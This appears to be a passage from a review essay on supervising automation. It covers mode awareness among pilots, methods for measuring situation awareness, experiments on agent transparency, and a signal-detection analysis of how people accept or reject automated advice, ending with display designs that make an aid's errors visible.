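That conclusion is fair, but five studies are very few. The meta-analysis also ranked conditions as different only when the difference was statistically significant, a method that Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about. Experiments with professionals tend to be small because professionals are hard to recruit, so the meta-analysis could easily have counted a real effect as zero. The five studies show that control room designers have no good reason to rely on the framework's predictions, but not that the predictions are false.

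Some practitioners had already reached that view. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration about airlines that wrote fixed levels of automation into their policies. Several later dropped them because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in combinations that do not fit a single scale from less to more automation. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone was finding levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. That response is weak evidence by itself, but the airlines had tried the framework in practice.

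Wickens, who helped develop the four-stage model, argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that some simplifications and elaborations can answer part of Kaber's concern. Sheridan, who helped invent the levels of automation, was less hopeful. EE World quotes him as saying that a science of dividing functions between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective".

Johnson and colleagues used the special issue to propose coactive design and interdependence analysis instead. This is more useful for designing a display, because a designer cannot work out what to put on the screen from a level of automation. The analysis of the hose task leads to a requirement that the operator can see the grip before the robot lifts, and anyone can check a prototype against it. The idea behind the analysis also has some early experimental support. A Delft University of Technology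 thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, found in simulations that the way people and agents depended on each other influenced how transparency and explanations affected their teamwork.

Interdependence analysis does not predict how well people will perform, and it is only as good as its ratings. If Boeing's engineers had recorded their three-second assumption about MCAS as a green rating for the crew, the table would have looked reassuring. The method also becomes laborious for larger systems, since ten tasks with two possible performers each allow 1,024 arrangements. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* notes that the usual models assume one person and one machine, although emergency and military work involves many of both.

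By 2019 Kaber was recommending both approaches, with levels of automation for the concept stage, when designers sketch which divisions of work are feasible, and coactive design for detailed design, prototype tests and systems already in use. This seems about right, provided that nobody treats the early sketch as a forecast of how operators will perform.

Neither approach settles whether operators should deal with many separate automatic devices or with a single agent that coordinates them all. Jamieson and Skraaning faced this question while planning highly automated nuclear plants, and found no useful guidance on it in the research on levels of automation. With twenty separate controllers, a crew has a lot to watch but can see which one has stopped. If the crew deals with a single agent instead, they only have to follow that agent, but they depend on it to report that a controller has stopped.

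## Whether seeing in helps people anticipate

The third premise of the argument for transparency is that seeing automation's workings helps people anticipate what will happen next. For example, when an agent reports that a controller has stopped, the crew still has to work out what the plant will do.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, use the term "mode awareness" for a supervisor's ability both to track what automation is doing and to anticipate what it will do. Their experiment with airline pilots shows that people can track what automation is doing and still fail to anticipate what it will do next.

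### Knowing the mode but not what follows

Twenty pilots each flew an hour-long trip in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had about 1,000 hours of experience on average with computerised cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training for one. The researchers built events and questions into the flight to test whether the pilots could anticipate what the flight management system would do. This system can fly a programmed route from take-off to landing.

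Just before take-off, the pilots had to say how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets the engines' power, drives the throttles to take-off power and pushes them forward again if the pilot pulls them back. From 64 knots, it leaves them wherever the pilot puts them. Pulling the throttles back is therefore enough at 80 knots, but at 40 knots the pilot must also disconnect the autothrottle. A pilot who forgets to disconnect it makes a mode error, giving a command that suits a different mode.

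Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the thrust and brake, and did not mention the autothrottle. Thirteen of them did not understand how it controls the throttles during take-off. The other three could describe its modes correctly in the debriefing but had not applied this knowledge, which Sarter and Woods call "inert". One of the four pilots who answered correctly thought that disconnecting the autothrottle was just standard procedure.

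The three pilots with inert knowledge knew what the automation was doing but did not foresee that it would undo their action. A label naming the mode would have given them no new information, but a warning that the throttles would move forward again might have helped. However, the pilots only described what they would do. In a real take-off, some might have felt the throttles move and held them back, as two said they would.

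Pilots had similar trouble on the approach to landing. Eight of the 20 switched on the approach mode, which should guide the aircraft down to the runway, without first selecting a lower altitude. They were surprised when the aircraft stayed level. They knew they had switched the mode on but had overlooked this condition for the descent.

Only one pilot could predict the full sequence of mode indications during take-off, and only five knew when the mode for abandoning a landing would become available. These scores may exaggerate the danger, since a pilot can fly safely without being able to recite such things. But a pilot who does not expect an indication is unlikely to notice when it is missing. When the experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides the descent, its symbols disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at, and some took several minutes to notice.

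### Automation surprises

An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without having just been instructed to, its users do not fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

The crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990 seems to have involved all three. As Sarter and Woods describe it, the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier, the selection also switched it into "open descent" mode. The engines went to idle, and the automation maintained speed by descending steeply, without applying any altitude limits in the programmed route. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover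 with the engines at idle.

Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise how close he was to the earlier altitude. So he had no reason to expect a mode change and may not have been watching the mode display closely enough to notice one.

If they are right, the premise that people foresee more because they see more is partly backwards. At Bangalore, the pilot probably failed to see the change because he had not foreseen it. Pilots look at the mode display when they expect a change, not all the time, so it is least useful to pilots who don't expect one, and they need it most. The alert that the NRC recommends before automatic mode changes would not depend on the pilot knowing when to look.

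Better displays directly address only the weak feedback. Gaps in understanding also call for training, although better feedback would help, since pilots who cannot see what the automation did have trouble learning from experience. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, another NASA paper, attributes mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, trouble understanding how the system behaves in it, and trouble predicting what it will do. A clearer label helps only with identifying the mode, which fits Woods and Sarter's doubts about adjusting mode labels.

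### How researchers measure anticipation

One common method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter stops a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks the participant about the situation. A supervisor of the supply vehicle might have to say which road it is on, why it left River Road and when it will reach the hospital. The experimenter compares the answers with what was happening in the simulation. The method is well suited to testing this premise because the experimenter can score questions about the future separately from those about the present.

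Sarter and Woods object that stopping the simulation disturbs the awareness it is meant to measure. The questions also give hints. A supervisor who had never thought about fuel may work out the right answer when asked, but nobody would ask in real work.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks participants to rate their own awareness. Its usual short form has three ratings: how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had available. The score is

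understanding − (demand − supply).

Suppose a new display raises a person's rating of understanding from 4 to 5 and of demand from 3 to 5, while supply stays at 4. The score falls from 5 to 4, even though the person understands more.

People also cannot report gaps they don't know they have. After the simulator flight, one of Sarter and Woods's pilots said, "I never knew that I did not know this." He might well have given himself a high rating before the flight. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, the systematic review of 17 experiments, suggests that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than their actual awareness.

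The two methods can therefore give different results even when both are working properly. If a display corrects a mistake that people did not know they were making, their SAGAT answers improve, but their SART ratings may not. A display that is merely reassuring could raise their SART ratings without improving their SAGAT answers.

The review describes one experiment, by Roth and colleagues, that used both SAGAT and SART. Participants checked an agent's plans for a mission that combined a helicopter with drones. The fuller display added symbols for the events that justified the agent's intervention, the projected outcomes and uncertainty. SAGAT scores improved for questions about mission planning and system management, but SART ratings showed no effect. The SAGAT result is better evidence of whether people could foresee more, because SAGAT compares their answers with the facts. The result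 does not show which of the added symbols was responsible.

Sarter and Woods preferred a third method, in which the experimenter builds in events that an aware operator would visibly respond to. This doesn't interrupt the work, but it only works if people act on what they foresee. Someone may also do the right thing for the wrong reason. One pilot, for example, disconnected the autothrottle because he thought it was standard procedure. The researchers therefore questioned participants afterwards.

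### Questions about the future

In the squad-member experiments, in which a robot accompanied soldiers, the results depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The fullest display did not clearly improve awareness in one experiment, but it improved both understanding and prediction in another.

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) is the study without a clear gain. The researchers split 45 students evenly among three displays. The simplest had icons for the state of a robot's battery, mechanics, communications and perception. The second added map zones where the ground, enemy fire or radio jamming could cause trouble, or where conditions were good. The fullest added the predicted state of the robot's resources at the end of the route and marked which zones were uncertain. The students watched six journeys and answered each of eight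 questions 18 times.

| Question | Status only | With map zones | With zones and projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| What type of hazard did the robot last go through? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The large gains come from the map zones, on questions that people could not answer using the simplest display. The researchers thought it unfair to judge the status-only group on these questions, so they left the questions out when comparing all three groups. On the four questions they did compare, the groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 percent. A combined test found a significant difference among the groups, but follow-up tests on the individual questions did not. The two fuller displays did not differ significantly either.

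This is weak evidence about foresight, because none of the eight questions, as worded, is about what the robot will do next. A student who knew exactly how much battery would be left at the end of the route would have gained no credit for it. The experiment also had just 15 people per display, enough to reliably detect only a large difference of roughly one standard deviation.

The later experiment, reported by Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, did include questions about the future. Participants looked for threats in a virtual environment while monitoring the robot. Each participant used all four displays, in varying order. The second display added the robot's main reason for its action, the third added its projected resource use and arrival time, and the fourth added its uncertainty.

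The projections improved both prediction and understanding, as the SAT model's developers reported in its defence. Perhaps a forecast that a route will drain the battery helps people see why the robot is avoiding that route. The gain in understanding was modest, as the choice of display accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit.

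This is better evidence than the 2015 study because of the questions asked and because comparing each participant with themselves removes much of the variation between people. But the result may partly reflect participants reading answers off the screen. If a screen displays an arrival time and the experimenter then asks for it, a correct answer doesn't require much foresight. A harder question would be what the robot will do if it finds the next bridge blocked, which participants could answer only if they had understood its priorities.

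### Telling people something new

A projection cannot improve people's foresight if they would have made it themselves. In an experiment by Guznov and colleagues, covered in the same review, participants supervised a simple robot on a track and put it back whenever it strayed. In one version, the robot reported what it perceived and did, for example that it had detected an obstacle on the right and was turning left. In the other, it added "in order to avoid a collision".

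The addition did not improve awareness, probably because few people need to be told why a robot is steering around an obstacle. It did increase reported workload, mostly on the scale for physical effort. Guznov and colleagues suspected that participants had counted the extra reading as physical work.

A drone's flight path is much harder to guess. In two studies by T. Chen, Campbell and colleagues, a different group from the SAT model's developers, participants supervised several drones. Their awareness improved when the display showed a drone's previous, present or projected path, and when the drone could exchange plain-language messages with them about what it could do by itself and where it needed help. Participants also reported less workload, and there was some evidence that they began evasive manoeuvres sooner.

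A line on a map is also quicker to use than a sentence. The operator can see whether the projected path crosses a hazard without imagining the route, whereas the obstacle robot's longer message gave people more to read without adding useful information.

More detail is not always more useful. In another squad-member study, awareness did not improve when the display added the factors underlying what it already showed. Daronnat et al. (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that explanations that describe the situation (descriptive) had a more positive effect on people than those that recommend what to do (prescriptive). That fits the idea that people need information to make their own predictions, though explanations can also help in other ways.

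Navigators can read a radar picture, but it doesn't show them which ships a collision-avoidance system classifies as dangerous. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested whether showing navigators this kind of information helps. In this 2024 experiment, 34 navigators interpreted such a system in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display disclosed different amounts of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

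The navigators' awareness improved as the display showed more, and their workload did not increase. Complex traffic generally made the task harder, but navigators with a more transparent display understood the system's reasoning well even in heavy traffic. Of these experiments, this one is the most persuasive for professional work, because the participants were navigators and the situations resembled those they meet on the job.

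However, this is stronger evidence about comprehension than about prediction. The navigators also took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the screen showed its reasoning. A few extra seconds hardly matter with 18 minutes of planned track ahead of the ship. In a crowded harbour, the same delay could leave the navigator too little time to turn, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical applications.

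### Watching and acting

People who may have to act have more reason to look ahead than people who only watch and can wait to see what the automation does, which could explain some of the results. In the table, "better" means awareness improved with the fuller display.

| Experiment | What participants did | What the fuller display added | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight paths | Watched, and steered drones away from hazards | Previous, present or projected path | Better |
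| Helicopter and drones | Checked proposed plans | Reasons, outcomes, uncertainty | Better on SAGAT, no change on SART |
| Obstacle robot | Watched, and put the robot back on track | Purpose of each turn | No change |
| Squad member, 2015 | Watched the robot | Map zones, then projections and uncertainty | No clear gain |
| Squad member, 2017 | Watched the robot and looked for threats | Reasons, projections, uncertainty | Better with projections |
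| Ship | Interpreted the system's decisions | Reasoning and input data | Better |

Whether people had to act does not explain the pattern by itself. The supervisors of the obstacle robot had to intervene and gained nothing, while participants in the 2017 squad-member study could not intervene and still predicted better. The nuclear simulator studies, in which licensed operators had to run a plant, had mixed results. Whether people received new information fits the results better, except in the 2015 study, which had no questions about the future. But it is easy to call information "new" after learning that it helped, and the experiments also differed in tasks, participants and measures.

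A fairer test would vary both factors in one experiment. Half the participants would see a projection they could easily have made themselves, and half would see one they could not. Within each half, some could take over and others could only watch. Everyone would then answer the same questions about the future, including some that the display did not answer.

For now, the premise looks sound for displays that show future events people could not easily predict themselves, such as the path of a drone. It is weak for displays that only add explanations. Even people who understand the automation correctly may not recall what they know when they need it, as happened with the pilots who misjudged the rejected take-off.

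### Displays in automated cars

Drivers of automated cars may need foresight more than most supervisors do, because they sometimes have only seconds to take over. The review found two experiments on automated driving that met its criteria. In one, the interface followed Lyons's model and showed when the automated mode was available, what the car had detected, what it was doing and why, but awareness did not improve. The other tested how a car's explanations affected trust, anxiety, workload and other outcomes, but did not measure awareness.

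Participants in both experiments only watched and never had to take over, so the results provide little evidence about drivers who have to take the wheel. It is also often obvious what a car is about to do. A passenger who can see a slow lorry ahead learns little from a message that the car is about to overtake it.

The car's limits are harder to see from the driver's seat. Suppose an automated car depends on lane markings that end 300 metres ahead. At 108 km/h the car covers 30 metres a second, so a warning at that point gives the driver ten seconds to look up, understand the road and take over. Without the warning, the driver may find out only when the car starts to drift. A display that says "keeping to lane" would be accurate until the markings ended, but it wouldn't show that they were about to end.

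Some evidence supports showing drivers when automation is uncertain, a simpler form of the confidence ratings that accompany automated advice. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite a study of drivers by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) among the evidence that people and machines perform better together when the machine displays its uncertainty. In the squad-member experiment, showing uncertainty added no benefit, but participants did not have to take over from the robot. A driver who learns that the car is having trouble detecting the lane can put down the phone and hold the wheel before knowing whether the car will fail.

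## Accepting and rejecting automated advice

The fourth premise of the argument for transparency is that foresight leads to better decisions and interventions. A driver who learns that the car is having trouble, for example, still has to respond correctly. This premise is easiest to test when automation makes a proposal and the supervisor accepts or rejects it, because the experimenter knows in advance which proposals are wrong.

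A single accuracy score can mislead. If an aid is right three times out of four, a person who accepts every proposal without reading it will be right just as often.

### Hits, correct rejections and bias

Researchers measure the hit rate, which is the share of correct proposals that people accept, separately from the correct rejection rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that they reject. A person who accepts everything has a hit rate of 100 percent and a correct rejection rate of zero.

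Signal detection theory turns the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, d′, and a measure of bias, c. Let *H* be the hit rate and *F* the share of wrong proposals that people accept, which is one minus the correct rejection rate. Then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, and d′ grows as they get better at telling the two apart. A negative c means that they lean towards agreeing, which is agreement bias.

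In an invented example, an aid that is 75 percent reliable advises on 200 missions, so 150 of its proposals are right and 50 are wrong.

| Supervisor | Hits | Correct rejections | d′ | c | Right decisions | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | – | – | 150 (75%) | 50 |
| Uses a plain display | 80% | 60% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 150 (75%) | 20 |
| Uses a display with reasons | 90% | 60% | 1.53 | −0.51 | 165 (82.5%) | 20 |
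| Uses a display that exposes errors | 80% | 90% | 2.12 | +0.22 | 165 (82.5%) | 5 |

The supervisor with the plain display rejects 30 wrong proposals but also 30 good ones, and so is no more accurate than someone who accepts everything. Adding reasons to the display raises both accuracy and d′, but only because the supervisor accepts more good proposals. That supervisor still accepts 20 wrong ones. The last supervisor is as accurate as the one given reasons but accepts a quarter as many wrong proposals.

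The rise in d′ from 1.09 to 1.53 means the supervisor got better at telling good advice from bad. If the supervisor's bias had stayed at −0.29, this gain would have raised hits to about 86 percent and correct rejections to about 68 percent, and the supervisor would have caught four more errors. But the supervisor also became more inclined to agree with the advice, which cancelled the improvement in catching errors.

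Whether a lean towards agreement is harmful depends on how often the advice is right and how serious each kind of mistake is. When an aid is right three times out of four, a supervisor who is unsure should usually accept its advice. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the standard model gives the most correct decisions when c equals −1.10 divided by d′ (1.10 is the natural logarithm of the three-to-one odds that the advice is right). For the supervisor with reasons, that would be −0.72, a stronger lean than the one in the table. But if accepting a wrong proposal is three times as serious as rejecting a right one, the best value of c is zero.

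### An experiment with 200 missions

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a large experiment with results much like the second and third rows of that table.

In the experiment, 131 undergraduates each chose between two uninhabited vehicles on 200 missions. They compared the vehicles on how soon they would arrive, how easily others could discover them and how much fuel they would use. Each criterion had a percentage weight, such as 45, 45 and 10 on a hard mission or 80, 10 and 10 on an easy one. A map showed four conditions such as rain, each with a number for its effect, but only those on a vehicle's path counted.

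An aid called the Recommender labeled the vehicle it rated higher as Plan A and the other as Plan B. The students had 25 seconds to choose, then learned whether they and the Recommender had been right. The Recommender was wrong on a quarter of the missions because it missed a relevant condition, got a condition's effect wrong, or both.

Every student used each of two displays for 100 missions. The low-transparency display showed only the importance the Recommender assigned to each factor, using the size of the rows in a table. The high-transparency display also labelled each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each factor and drew bar graphs of the scores. It put a symbol above the bars for every condition the Recommender had counted, with the amount added or subtracted. It also outlined the better vehicle's bar in green.

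The high-transparency display therefore contained the evidence needed to catch the errors. The rain symbol was absent from the graph if the Recommender had left out the rain, and the number was wrong if it had miscalculated the effect. Tatasciore and colleagues also put harmless errors into a tenth of the missions with correct advice, so that students could not simply reject a plan whenever they found a mistake.

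| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust rating (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The differences were statistically significant on every measure except correct rejections. Students with the fuller display decided faster, found the work slightly easier and accepted more good advice. But they accepted about seven of the 25 wrong proposals in each block of 100 missions, the same as before.

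Tatasciore and colleagues conclude that the results strongly support transparency as a design principle, but warn that it may lead people to over-rely on incorrect advice. How much this warning matters depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were equally serious, the best bias at these levels of sensitivity would have been about −0.61 with the low-transparency display and −0.51 with the high-transparency one. The students leaned towards agreement less than that with both displays, and the high-transparency display brought them closer to the ideal. That display was therefore an improvement for a task in which both mistakes waste the same amount of fuel, but in a task where a wrong acceptance could lose the vehicle, it would have left the rate of the more serious mistake almost unchanged.

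Wrong advice seems to have done some harm. In the practice missions, which they did without the Recommender, the students chose the right vehicle about 83 percent of the time. When the Recommender was later wrong, they chose correctly only 72 or 73 percent of the time, even though they had practised more. Some of them apparently gave up a correct answer they would have reached alone. The comparison is rough, since there were only 20 practice missions and they may have differed in difficulty.

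### Confidence ratings

About half of the students also saw a confidence rating with each proposal. The rating was either "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the training explained that these meant 90 and 60 percent. The ratings were accurate, since 45 of the 50 highly confident proposals in each block were right, as were 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones.

Students who saw the ratings had nearly the same hits, correct rejections and sensitivity as those who didn't, and reported the same workload and trust. They still paid attention to the ratings, agreeing more readily when the Recommender's confidence was high, but they were no better at telling which proposals were wrong. On missions with high confidence, they accepted 91 percent of the right proposals and rejected 64 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 87 and 74 percent when the Recommender was only somewhat confident.

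On the high-confidence missions, the students' rates work out to about 88 percent correct decisions. If they had accepted all the advice, they would have been right 90 percent of the time but would have caught none of the errors.

Tatasciore and colleagues found that the rating had much the same effect with either display. They had expected students to study the reasoning more closely when the rating was low, which would have made the fuller display most useful on those missions.

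Pilots in an earlier study did benefit from confidence ratings. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter tested an aid that helps pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft in flight. Some pilots saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence, and others learned only its overall reliability. Those who saw the updates were less likely to accept wrong advice.

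The difference probably lies in how often low-confidence advice was correct. As Tatasciore and colleagues point out, the icing aid was right 89 percent of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25 percent when it was low. A pilot who rejected every low-confidence proposal would be right three times out of four, and some pilots reported doing this. In the vehicle task, a student who did the same would be right only 40 percent of the time, because even the proposals rated somewhat confident were more often right than wrong. A confidence rating is most useful when it changes whether a person should accept the advice. Even in the icing task, pilots who rejected all low-confidence advice also rejected the quarter of it that was correct.

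Other experiments have found no benefit even when the aid gave finer ratings. Tatasciore and colleagues cite work by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. An aid expressed its certainty as a score, as odds such as 39:1 or as a percentage, and none of these formats helped. Graded alarms have done better, but in those experiments people also had a second task, which left them less time to check.

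### Other experiments on choosing vehicles

The main evidence that a display can increase correct rejections comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), one of the experiments that the SAT model's developers cite to defend it. Participants chose between two plans for unmanned vehicles, completing eight missions with each of three displays. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions.

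According to Bhaskara, adding the agent's reasoning raised hits by 11 percentage points to 87 percent, and correct rejections by 12 points to 67 percent. Adding statements of uncertainty raised hits by a further two points and correct rejections to 81 percent. Response bias (c), calculated from these group rates, moved from about −0.34 to −0.17, so participants were less inclined to agree when they saw what the agent was unsure about. Neither response time nor workload increased.

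These participants may have caught more errors because of the kind of error the agent made. Its stated reasons were always accurate, but its advice was wrong when it had not allowed for outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted. Participants had received this information in messages, so they could compare it with the agent's reasoning. In the 2024 experiment, the mistake was in the displayed reasoning itself.

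The uncertainty statements were also more specific than a confidence rating. A sentence about how fog might affect a vehicle's speed points the reader to one input, while "somewhat confident" indicates only that something may be wrong.

But the result needs more support. Each participant had only three chances per display to reject bad advice. In their replication, Stowers and colleagues found the highest hit rate when the display included uncertainty, but in the version Bhaskara reviewed, they did not report whether the differences were statistically significant. Participants also gave that display the lowest usability scores.

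Most later experiments have not reproduced the gain in correct rejections. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment led by Bhaskara in which a more transparent display made participants agree with the automation more often and reject fewer wrong proposals. It also made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a 2023 paper from the same research group as the 2024 experiment, tested 193 people on 120 missions. The aid was reliable on either 65 or 90 percent of them. One display showed the aid's final scores, and a fuller one also showed how the aid worked them out. To earn a hit, participants had to accept the right plan and correctly judge whether the aid's information was accurate.

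When shown only the final scores, people using the less reliable aid scored fewer hits. The fuller display removed this disadvantage, so the aid's poor reputation no longer made people less likely to accept its good advice. But an aid's good reputation still made people more likely to accept its bad advice. With the fuller display, people rejected only 65 percent of the more reliable aid's wrong plans, compared with 76 percent of the less reliable aid's.

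This result is awkward for designers because engineers will normally try to make the aid more reliable. In this experiment, supervisors with a more reliable aid encountered fewer errors but let a larger share of them through, a small-scale example of Endsley's automation conundrum.

| Experiment | What the fuller display added | Hits | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Reasons | 76% to 87% | 55% to 67% |
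| Mercado and colleagues | Uncertainty, on top of reasons | 87% to 89% | 67% to 81% |
| *Transparent Automated Advice* | How the aid worked out its scores | 88% to 94% | No clear change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Reasons and projected effects | 86% to 91% | 72% to 73% |

The psychologist Shayne Loft worked on the 2021, 2023 and 2024 experiments, which all used vehicle-selection tasks. The repeated failure to improve correct rejections is therefore fairly well established for that kind of task but less so for others. Most participants in the 2023 and 2024 experiments were students, and professionals would have more knowledge of their own to compare with the aid's reasons.

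### Complacency and the stakes

A complacent supervisor accepts wrong advice because they have stopped checking it. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examines this in the two RoboLeader experiments on rerouting a convoy.

In the first experiment, where participants knew nothing about the alternative route, the agent's reasons reduced complacency except when the agent also gave the age of its report. Participants also received messages from a commander confirming whether there was activity on the main route. The reasons may have helped by giving participants something to compare with those messages.

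In the second experiment, participants could see what lay on both routes. The agent's reasons now had little effect on complacency, probably because people could judge much of the situation themselves. Showing the age of the report again seemed to do harm, since participants decided faster and performed worse. Individual differences mattered more than in the first experiment. Wright and colleagues conclude that more information about the surroundings may offset some of the harm from an ambiguous explanation.

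Raising the stakes can also make people check automated advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) used payments to make some vehicle choices riskier than others. Participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator, but this cost them money.

On high-risk decisions, people checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. They also reported a higher workload, which Loft and colleagues consider acceptable given the better results. A more transparent display did not make decisions more accurate, but people with it used the calculator less and, unlike people without it, did not take longer over high-risk decisions.

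Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit because people saved time and money and were no less accurate. That is reasonable if the display served the same purpose as the calculator. But participants who stop slowing down for risky decisions have lost a useful habit. The display came from the same system as the advice, so without the calculator as an independent check, participants would find it harder to catch an error that affected both.

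### Separating information from the recommendation

All of these experiments gave people reasons together with a recommendation, so it was unclear which had affected them. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects.

In one study, 142 students worked through 120 vehicle-selection missions, half with a recommendation and half without. One group saw no extra information. A second saw the system's final scores for each vehicle, and a third also saw how the system had calculated them. The recommendation was right on 82.5 percent of missions. After each choice, the second and third groups had three seconds to say whether the displayed information was accurate.

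Gegoff and colleagues expected people to examine the information more carefully when they had no recommendation about which vehicle to choose. They therefore expected the information to improve decisions most in that condition. The results supported the first prediction, but the effect was small. Students judged the accuracy of the information correctly on 94 percent of missions without a recommendation and 93 percent with one, a statistically significant difference.

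The second prediction failed. Extra information raised the share of correct choices to 91 percent when it came with a recommendation and made no clear difference without one. However, Gegoff and colleagues found no significant interaction between information and recommendations, so the experiment does not establish that information helps more alongside a recommendation. It does show that removing the recommendation made choices less accurate, as students chose the right vehicle on 89 percent of missions with one and 85 percent without.

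The experiment may understate how much a recommendation discourages checking. Students knew they would have to judge the information after every mission, with or without advice, and they got feedback on their answer, which few workplaces require. The high scores also suggest that the errors were not especially hard to find for students who were looking for them. But requiring people to judge the information does not guarantee that they will reject wrong advice. Participants in the 2023 experiment had to judge the aid's information too, and they rejected only 65 percent of the reliable aid's wrong plans.

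Wrong recommendations have caused a larger drop in performance among pilots. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, another icing study, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display, which shows the pilot what to do. Both aids helped when they were accurate. When the aids were wrong, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, particularly with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter et al. suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

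The two studies do not settle whether an aid should give information or advice. The students were somewhat less accurate across all missions when the recommendation was withheld, while commands hurt the pilots' performance most when the aid was wrong. To choose, a designer would have to know how often the aid is wrong and how bad the consequences are when someone follows it.

### Why reasons persuade

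In the 2024 experiment, the high-transparency display showed evidence supporting the correct advice. The symbols matched the map, the numbers added up and the green outlines mostly pointed to Plan A. This gave students good reason to accept the advice, and the rise in hits shows that they did.

Wrong advice looked almost the same as correct advice. Suppose vehicle A would take 30 minutes and vehicle B 35, but rain on A's path adds 10 minutes, so B is faster. If the aid misses the rain, the graph shows a 30-minute bar for A with a green outline and an empty space above it. To find the error, the student has to see on the map that rain is on A's path, then notice that a symbol is missing from another part of the screen. The labels and outlines don't help, because the aid produced them from the same faulty calculation.

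Checking also rarely seems worth the effort. If the aid is right 90 percent of the time, nine out of ten checks change nothing. According to theories of supervisory monitoring, people look where they expect to learn something useful. This would explain why participants in the 2023 experiment caught a smaller share of the more reliable aid's errors, and it fits the extra checking on high-risk decisions. Gegoff and colleagues cite a computational model that suggests another possible cause, which is that people hold back decisions that disagree with a recommendation.

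Explaining the basis for automated advice can make people more likely to follow it, even before they use the explanation to check a proposal. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions in a simplified maritime task. People who were told beforehand which features of the situation the aid used followed it more and performed better as a result. They could not have learned from these instructions which proposals were wrong.

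The vehicle-selection experiments from 2023, 2024 and 2025 did not track where people looked, so persuasion is still only a likely explanation for their results. The 2023 paper notes that participants may have read the reasoning without understanding it. In that case they would need a simpler display or more training, whereas people who do not look at all need a reason to look. Users who miss errors in an AI agent's work could be misunderstanding what they read or not looking at it.

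### Making errors stand out

A better display would put the aid's inputs next to the evidence it should have used. In the rain example, it could list every condition on each vehicle's path, with the reported effect in one column and the effect that the aid counted in the next:

| Condition on A's path | Reported effect | Counted by the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | +10 minutes | Not counted |
| Light traffic | −2 minutes | −2 minutes |

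The missing rain now appears as a mismatch instead of an empty space. A miscalculation would appear the same way, for example as "+10 minutes" beside "+1 minute". The ecological display of the leaking tank worked similarly, using a slanted line to show that two quantities no longer agreed.

Software that can compare the columns should correct the advice itself when the reported effect is certain to be right, just as Boeing made MCAS compare its two sensors. The table is for cases that need a person's judgement. For example, the aid may have ignored the rain because of a later report that it had stopped, and a supervisor who has just spoken to someone on the road may know which report to believe.

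The display could also show what would change the recommendation: "A is faster unless delays on its path exceed 5 minutes." A supervisor who has seen the rain then only needs to compare a 10-minute delay with the 5-minute limit. Like the uncertainty statements in the Mercado experiment, this directs attention to an input, but it also shows how large an error in that input would change the recommendation.

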